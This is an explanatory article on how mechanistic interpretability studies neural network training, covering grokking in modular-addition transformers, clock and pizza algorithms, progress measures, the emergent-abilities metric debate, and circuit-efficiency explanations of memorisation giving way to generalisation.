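# How mechanistic interpretability studies the training of neural networks: what changes, why models generalise, and how far the path is fixed

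## The questions, and how a network is followed through training

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and which parts of the network carry them out. Most of this work studies finished networks. A smaller body of work applies the same methods to networks that are still training. It studies training dynamics, which are the changes in a network's weights, internal computations and behaviour over the course of training.

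Neel Nanda, who took part in several of the early studies, included the main questions in a list of open problems for the field. What changes inside a model as it trains? Why does it generalise, or give correct outputs on inputs not in its training data? How much of its route to the final solution is directed and the same from run to run, rather than a random walk? Nanda was especially interested in phase transitions, which are large changes in behaviour or internal structure within a short stretch of training. The two best-known cases are grokking, in which a small network generalises long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, and the abrupt appearance of induction heads, components that language models use to continue a sequence from earlier in the text.

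### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5.

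Gradient descent is the rule for changing the weights. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and each step moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. Many runs add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with small weights.

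Randomness in training comes mainly from the initial weights and the order of the data. A random number generator sets both, starting from a number called the seed. Repeating a run with the same seed produces the same network, barring hardware quirks, while changing the seed gives another run of the same set-up. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. With enough checkpoints, a researcher can examine the network as it was at any stage of a run. Few people can afford to train a large language model for this purpose, which is why the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives so much credit to public model families that come with their checkpoints.

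*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, and knows the exact equation that drives the changes. The process is still hard to understand because it is complex, with all the weights changing at once and each change altering the gradients for the other weights.

### What there is to see inside

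Most current language models are transformers, as are many of the small networks that researchers train for study. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier token, then copies information in those proportions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Because the heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, a researcher can ask how much one head contributed to one prediction.

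A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. If the activation vector points further along a certain direction whenever the text is in French, that direction is a candidate for a "French" feature. Besides this correlation, Barez and colleagues require that pushing the activations along the direction changes the associated behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

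The standard test of such claims is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. For example, researchers might set a neuron's output to zero and measure how many more pictures the network gets wrong. Ablating part of the final checkpoint can show that the finished network depends on that part, but not what the part did earlier in training or why training produced it.

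### Why generalisation needs explaining

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made it seem strange that a network trained on thousands of pictures of cats can recognise a new cat. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, the network got 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a truck might be labelled "frog", and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. The network still got 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

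The result also held for larger images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories without retuning. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor.

Classical learning theory explains generalisation through the capacity of a model class, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any data. If the capacity is low, a good fit to enough training data is unlikely to be an accident, and theorems guarantee that the error on new data will probably be close to the error on the training data. A network that can fit random labels has no such guarantee. Regularisers such as weight decay, which limit how flexibly a network fits its data, account for only a little of its generalisation on real labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network with weight decay and random cropping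 of the pictures, its test accuracy was 89.05%, compared with 85.75% without either.

Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and some of them are useless on new data. It is still unclear why training on real labels arrives at a good one. For linear models, SGD is known to settle on a solution with small weights among all those that fit, and many theorists have extrapolated from this to a general tendency of training towards simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think this explanation is incomplete, because the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to its success on new data, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the model.

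Mechanistic interpretability instead starts with a particular network that generalises. Researchers work out what it computes, then examine earlier checkpoints to see what it computed before and what caused the change. Even a complete answer would cover only that network, but it could give "simple" a definite meaning, such as the size of the weights that one identified circuit needs compared with another.

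### Three questions inside "directed or random"

Nanda's contrast between a directed path and a random walk takes in several questions, which can have different answers for the same network.

Suppose a test score lies flat for thousands of steps and then shoots up. Was the network getting closer to the solution all along, or did it stumble on the solution? To find out, researchers look for a progress measure, a quantity that changes gradually as a mechanism forms and so can move before behaviour does. If such a measure climbs during the flat stretch, the progress was real and the test score was too crude to register it. Blind search would leave a different trace. Every step would have the same small chance of success, so a run that had already failed for 10,000 steps would, on average, have just as long still to wait as a run that had only begun. (Merely failing to find a progress measure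 is weak evidence for blind search, since people may have tried the wrong ones.)

A single run can't show whether different runs pass through the same stages. To test this, researchers train the same set-up with several random seeds, save checkpoints on the same schedule, and record when each ability or circuit appears. These may appear at different times in different runs but in the same order. If the order also differs, there is no common sequence of stages to explain.

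Researchers also ask whether the runs end in the same solution. Two networks can reach the same test accuracy with different algorithms, so better evidence comes from comparing their circuits or testing them on unusual inputs where the candidate algorithms would disagree. Path dependence is the degree to which small differences early in training lead to different final solutions. To find when the outcome becomes settled, researchers copy a checkpoint, continue training the copies with different random choices, and see whether they reach the same solution.

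Whether a process makes steady progress and whether it always ends in the same place are separate questions. A ball released on a ridge rolls steadily downhill, but a slight nudge at the top decides which valley it reaches. Someone trying random combinations on a lock makes no progress until it opens, yet everyone who opens it has found the same combination.

### When the jump is in the measurement

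Before asking why something changed suddenly, one has to check that the change was sudden. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. A strict metric gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, which happens with probability p¹⁰. A more lenient metric counts the wrong tokens, which average 10(1 − p).

| Accuracy per token, p | Exact match, p¹⁰ | Wrong tokens out of ten |
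|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The exact-match score stays close to zero as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but it jumps from 35% to 90% with the much smaller increase in p from 0.9 to 0.99. A small test makes the early part look even flatter. At p = 0.5, only about one answer in a thousand is entirely right, so the score on a 200-question test will most likely be zero.

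The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how sudden a change looks. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change that lasts from step 50,000 to the end fills half of a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it fills about 6% and looks abrupt. Early changes look more gradual on the logarithmic axis, because the first 1,000 steps take up 60% of it but only 1% of the linear axis.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly, and since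 the loss is −log p, the accuracy per token rises smoothly too. A metric that requires many correct tokens in a row turns this smooth rise into a sharp one.

They tested the idea on models of the GPT-3 family, which seemed to learn to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers abruptly as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the strict metric but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, exact match and a multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities people had claimed, and both metrics give either full credit or none. The argument is about model size, but p can also rise with training steps, and the curve bends in the same way.

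The scoring rule doesn't explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on twelve sets of tasks. On eight of them, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, including MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in subjects such as law and computer science, all three models did no better than guessing until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese examination, they also used continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The flat stretch remained, so the scoring rule had not created the threshold. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, though, so the result is better evidence that improvement starts late than that it happens suddenly.

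Barez and colleagues argue that the choice of metric explains some reported transitions, but that others show up in continuous metrics and in the internal representations of single runs. They also describe the opposite error, mistaking sudden changes for gradual ones. A language model's total loss averages over a vast number of small abilities, so it can fall smoothly even if each ability arrives abruptly, provided they arrive at different times. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing sudden happened. Nanda advises plotting both kinds of metric on both kinds of axis.

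### Is the history worth studying?

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks studying training is essential to understanding a model. Adapting a famous remark about biology and evolution, Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". The title of Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, is a label for methods that examine only a model's final state. The essay argues that without the model's history, it is hard to tell a useful analysis of its insides from a pleasing story.

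Class-selective neurons are a good example. These neurons in an image network respond strongly to one class of picture and weakly to the rest, so each seems to represent a single class. Yet earlier studies had found that ablating them from a finished network does little harm and occasionally helps. To find out why they exist, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, examined the training of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They scored every neuron from 0 (the same average response to all classes) to 1 (a response to one class only). In the early and middle layers, the average score rose sharply in the first epoch and fell back within the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons hurt accuracy more in those first epochs than later, although ablating random neurons hurt even more throughout.

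Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss that discouraged selectivity. The network ended up significantly worse when the penalty applied from the start, but did about as well as an unpenalised network when it applied only from epoch 5 onwards. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because it involves an intervention, with the late penalty as a control. It isn't conclusive, because other experiments have found that networks are generally easy to damage early in training, so some of the harm may have come from the disturbance itself. They also don't know how the selective neurons help. Still, the selective neurons that remain in those layers at the end of training look like leftovers, and someone who saw only the finished network could easily have taken them for the way it recognises things.

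Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case in a broader argument. Interpretability usually asks why a model gave a certain output, and they want it to ask why the model developed the behaviour. They would judge the field's progress by whether it can predict a property of a model before training finishes, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties one wants. Developers usually train a model first and repair it afterwards, but the paper notes that these repairs can be brittle. Further training on harmless data sometimes undoes a model's safety training.

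Nanda is less sure that understanding a finished model requires any of this. A trained network already has more dimensions than anyone can keep in their head, and studying its training adds time as another. Nanda mainly wants to understand particular frontier systems. That may not require knowing how they developed during training, though it might if models turn out to be full of leftovers like the selective neurons. Nanda also sees a risk that superficial insights into training will help people build better models faster without helping them understand how the models work.

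Nanda advises those who study training anyway to understand the final model first. To make a progress measure, researchers usually work out the finished mechanism, build a measure from it, and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. As Barez and colleagues observe, nearly all the evidence for early internal signs of a coming change is therefore retrospective, found by people who already knew what they were looking for.

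## Modular addition: a general algorithm grows while test accuracy stays flat

Modular addition is the task on which researchers have most fully followed Nanda's advice to understand the final model first. Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. There are only p² possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

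### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Each network trained on some cells of a table and had to fill in the rest.

In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Its training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its half of the table.

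The delay depended on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25–30% of the table, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

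For modular addition, plots of the output weights sometimes showed the numbers arranged in a circle. Power and colleagues did not work out how the networks used this arrangement, or what was changing during the long period when test accuracy stayed flat.

### How the finished network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied both questions by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The transformer had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It read the three tokens "a b =" and gave its answer at the equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

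The finished network adds numbers by rotating around circles. For a handful of whole numbers k, called frequencies, its embedding (the vector for each input token) contains

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to a. The frequency is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle before it returns to its starting point. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, and this network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

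The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs according to the standard identities for the sum of two angles. With x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p, these are

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The identities require multiplication. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the vector it copies by a weight that depends on a and b. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit. The output weights use one more identity to turn the cosine and sine of the summed angle into cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), then add up the results for all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

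Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart, or 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

That is the point at 102.9°, where the number 2 sits. No separate step is needed to take the remainder, because going past a full turn does it automatically. The scores for the seven candidates are:

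| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer here, but three give a much larger margin. The extra frequencies matter more for p = 113. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the right answer.

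Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's outputs. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. When they replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remainder had been making the predictions slightly worse. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

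### Measuring the algorithm before it shows

The outputs are a sum of waves in a and b, so Nanda and colleagues could delete chosen frequencies from the outputs of any checkpoint. They used these deletions to build two progress measures.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the final network's key frequencies remain in the outputs. It is low if the general algorithm can already do the task on its own.

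*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised its training pairs hardly needs those frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm even for pairs it has memorised.

These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
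|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, training and test loss both stay flat while the network shifts from memorising the training answers to computing them with a general algorithm. Its weights also shrink overall. The general algorithm is in place before test accuracy rises, but the remains of memorisation add errors to the outputs on unseen pairs. Deleting those remains by hand makes the network generalise earlier. Otherwise, test accuracy jumps when training removes them, and the size of the weights drops sharply at the same time.

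This is good evidence against blind search, at least for this network. However, the phases are somewhat less distinct than their names suggest. Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the circuit is still getting stronger while the memorised part disappears. The measures also depend on knowing which frequencies the final network will use. Nanda and colleagues tried a version without that knowledge, deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest excluded loss, and the curves looked broadly similar. Even that version requires knowing to look for waves. The measures also can't predict when test accuracy will jump.

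He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a less clean division between memorisation and the general algorithm in a two-layer network without attention. They trained it on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, individual neurons had already begun to favour single frequencies, though with a lot of noise at the others. The memorised solution was a distorted version of the general one. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the final frequencies were still unused at the end of memorisation. The set-ups differ too much to say why, but memorisation and the general algorithm evidently don't have to be unrelated mechanisms.

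Without weight decay or some other regulariser, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised, and excluded loss didn't rise. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay. Why a network leaves a solution that already fits its data, and why this takes so long, is a separate question.

### The same algorithm with different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the run with four more seeds. All five networks learned the same algorithm, but no two used the same set of frequencies:

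| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The phases came in the same order in all five runs. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in each, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

It makes sense that the frequencies vary. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a nonzero k (modulo 113) only shuffles the numbers, and sums still come out right. The circle at frequency 14 is therefore the circle at frequency 1 with its labels rearranged. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the full addition table does not favour either frequency.

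### Clocks and pizzas

Changing the architecture seems to change more than the frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm above the "clock" and compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which uses the same weights for every input, so its attention layer could only average the two embeddings, not multiply them.

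The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them:

cos(πk(a−b)/p) × [cos(πk(a+b)/p), sin(πk(a+b)/p)]

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the answer depends only on which line the midpoint is on. (Zhong and colleagues picture the regions around these lines as slices of pizza.) To read off the answer, the MLP has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and MLP neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting logit is

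|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

which is the clock's cosine multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the factor is close to zero. In the example with 5 and 4 modulo 7, the factor is 0.90 at frequency 1 but only 0.22 at frequency 3. A pizza network needs several frequencies partly because each one fails on different pairs.

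The extra factor lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in the embeddings, the standard transformer still got every answer right, while the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Its errors were concentrated at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

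They then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Those with weak attention mostly learned pizzas and those with strong attention mostly learned clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks. These comparisons covered only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, and just 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had such embeddings. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

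To confirm that the MLP doubles the angle, Zhong and colleagues listed its outputs for every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later explained how it does so. They interpret the layer as performing numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve.

### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders on division by several suitable numbers. For instance, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. In one of Zhong and colleagues'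 pizza networks, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so it roughly tracks the remainder on division by 4. Other groups have other spacings, and together the groups identify the answer. The clock network has groups of the same kind.

In the later paper *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each type, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the flat disc expected of a pizza. They also proved that the inputs to such a group cannot form the clock's circle if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b and the offsets of the two waves follow the same distribution. Under these conditions, the only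 possible shapes are the disc and a torus (the surface of a ring). They found the torus in a network that received the two embeddings side by side.

This undermines the idea that the two architectures represent the numbers in unrelated ways. Zhong and colleagues still found real differences in the networks' outputs, however. Two networks can form the same shape in one layer and process it differently afterwards. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is.

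The question of universality, whether different networks learn the same circuits for the same task, extends beyond addition. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and that can be undone. The rearrangements of five objects are another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that the addition algorithm extends to every group, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recount. The general version replaces rotations of a circle with matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements combine, and each group has a limited list of such matrix families. Their evidence for universality was mixed. Every network used families from the same list, but which ones it learned, and in what order, varied from run to run, much as the frequencies do for addition.

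### What decides which frequencies win

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, examined whether the initial weights influence which frequencies a network keeps. Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency, but in their networks, trained on addition modulo 59, only three to five of the 29 frequencies survived training. The researchers reran training many times from the same initial embeddings, varying other random choices, and counted how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85.

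They also changed the initial strength of one frequency. When they made it much stronger than the rest, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Initial strength is therefore a cause of survival, though not the only one, because the same initial embeddings could lead to different frequencies surviving.

He and colleagues derived equations for this competition inside a single neuron. In their two-layer network, a neuron's input weights and output weights can each be written as a sum of waves. At a given frequency, let α be the size of the input wave, β the size of the output wave, and D the mismatch between their phases (how far each wave is shifted along the number line). For small initial weights and neurons that square their input, early training approximately follows

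dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt = pα² cos D
dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

Other frequencies don't appear in these equations, so each one grows independently. If the waves are well aligned, cos D is near 1 and both grow. If they are more than a quarter of a turn out, cos D is negative and both shrink until the alignment improves. Larger waves grow faster, so small advantages become large ones. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α = √2β for both, so that dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one starts 10% larger, then by the time it becomes infinite in these equations, the other has reached only 11 times its starting size. Real weights don't become infinite, because the equations hold only while the weights are small. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably outgrows the others.

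This explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency, but not why a whole network keeps only a few. In He and colleagues' network of 512 neurons, each of the 11 possible frequencies ended up in at least one neuron. The difference probably arises because Ding's and Nanda's networks pass all their numbers through a shared embedding of limited size, where frequencies compete across the whole network. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that larger embeddings kept more frequencies.

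With weight decay, a neuron develops a dominant frequency only if its initial weights allow that frequency to grow before the decay shrinks it away, according to the analysis in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, most neurons faded towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by a single frequency. When 10% of the training examples had random labels, a network trained without weight decay fitted everything, including the wrong labels, and got nothing right on the test set. A moderate amount of decay produced a network that generalised and did not fit the wrong labels, but with twice that amount training failed to converge.

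Wang and colleagues also explain why waves appear, whereas He and colleagues had built them into their analysis. For a fixed a, the correct answer is always b shifted by a places. Waves are the only patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged except in phase, so the training data splits the early dynamics into separate frequencies.

The initial weights matter this much only because the inputs contain all frequencies equally. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose input encoding can contain more of some frequencies than others. Its theory predicts that the network learns the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding, so the order comes from the data and depends much less on chance.

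### Selecting a circuit or building one

One possible reading of these results is that the circuit is present from the start and training merely selects it. The lottery ticket hypothesis similarly proposes that a random network contains small subnetworks that could, if trained alone, do as well as the whole network. Ding and colleagues point out that when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some linear projection of the random embeddings already gives a perfect circle for each frequency. When they froze random embeddings and trained only the rest of the network, the test loss was much lower once the embeddings were that large.

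Even when some projection would reveal a circle, the network has no working circuit until it learns that projection, combines the two inputs and connects the result to the right answers. In He and colleagues' equations, the input and output waves of a neuron start with unrelated phases, and training has to line them up. Even then, a single neuron's output contains errors, which cancel only across many neurons with different phases. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the output weights in modular addition networks typically become visibly organised before the embeddings settle. So although the initial weights mostly select the frequencies, training still has to build the circuit that uses them.

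A frequency that starts out strong can still die out during training. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies substantial initial strength and set all the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes the other died out and one of the near-zero frequencies grew instead, for reasons they could not explain.

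## Why the general solution replaces memorisation, and why it takes so long

Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network replaced its memorised answers with the trigonometric algorithm long after it had fitted its training data. An explanation of grokking has to account for both the replacement and the delay.

### Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the replacement to weight decay. Training with weight decay minimises a sum of two terms:

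L = L_train + (α/2)‖θ‖²

L_train is the average of −log p over the training pairs, ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the decay. L_train keeps falling after every training answer is right, because the network can still increase the right answer's probability by raising its logit further above the others. That usually takes larger weights, which increase the second term. The weights stop changing when the two effects balance.

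Suppose the network contains two circuits that both answer the training pairs correctly, one by memorisation and one by a general method. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces logits of the same size from smaller weights. If the more efficient circuit produces a larger share of the same total logits, L_train stays the same and the weight penalty falls. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss long after training accuracy reaches 100%, by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

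They worked out the final balance in a toy model. Each circuit is a fixed table of answers, and training changes only its strength w, the size of the logits it contributes. Let P be the norm of the weights that the circuit needs at strength 1. In a simple network of κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w needs weights of norm w^(1/κ) P. The loss becomes

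L = L_train(w_gen + w_mem) + (α/2)[(w_gen^(1/κ) P_gen)² + (w_mem^(1/κ) P_mem)²]

If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit ends up doing everything. If κ is below 2, both survive, with strengths in the proportion

w ∝ P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

One of Varma and colleagues' simulations uses κ = 1.2, P_gen = 1 and P_mem = 2. The exponent is then −3, so the general circuit ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorising circuit. If the two circuits must supply a total strength of 9, the squared norm is 155.8 when the memorising circuit supplies all of it, 38.9 when the general circuit does, and 36 when they split it 8:1 in the general circuit's favour.

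Efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using. A delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn, so the simulation gives it a much weaker start. The memorising circuit then takes over first, the general circuit grows noticeably only by about step 2,500, and the test loss falls after that. The delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and the test loss never fell when the general circuit was the less efficient one. These conditions are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation doesn't explain why a real general circuit is slow to learn, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

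### The critical dataset size

Every new training pair is one more thing for a memorising circuit to store, so the weights it needs grow with the dataset. A general circuit already gives the right answer to the new pair and needs nothing extra. With very little data, memorising should be cheaper. With a lot of data, the general method should be. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two are equally efficient. In the toy model with κ = 1.2, the balance shifts quickly around it:

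| Norm the memorising circuit needs (general circuit = 1) | General circuit's share of the logits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 34% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 66% |
| 2 | 89% |

The strength of the weight decay, α, does not affect these shares, so the critical size should be the same for any α above zero.

To test the premise, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorisers by training on random labels, which have no general pattern to learn. They produced general networks by training on large parts of the addition table modulo 113, and in these the trigonometric algorithm supplied over 95% of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorisers needed larger weights to produce the same logits, and the general networks did not. Results varied a lot between seeds, however, and the best memorisers were more efficient than some of the general networks.

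The theory also led them to look for two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One is *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, but with the smallest subsets, accuracy on all the other pairs fell from 100% to almost zero, although the network had met no new or contradictory examples. The change from strong to near-zero accuracy was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. They saw the same pattern in most of the nine other tasks they tried. If training reached the general solution only by chance, there would be no obvious reason for further training to undo it.

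In *semi-grokking*, test accuracy improves late but only to a middling level. This can happen in the toy model near the critical size if κ is below 2. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others paused at a middling accuracy and then generalised fully. One run on 1,532 pairs reached 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, then rose to 100% as its weights suddenly shrank. Varma and colleagues suspect that a more efficient general circuit had taken over, but they don't know why the same run's test loss rose again at epoch 32 million.

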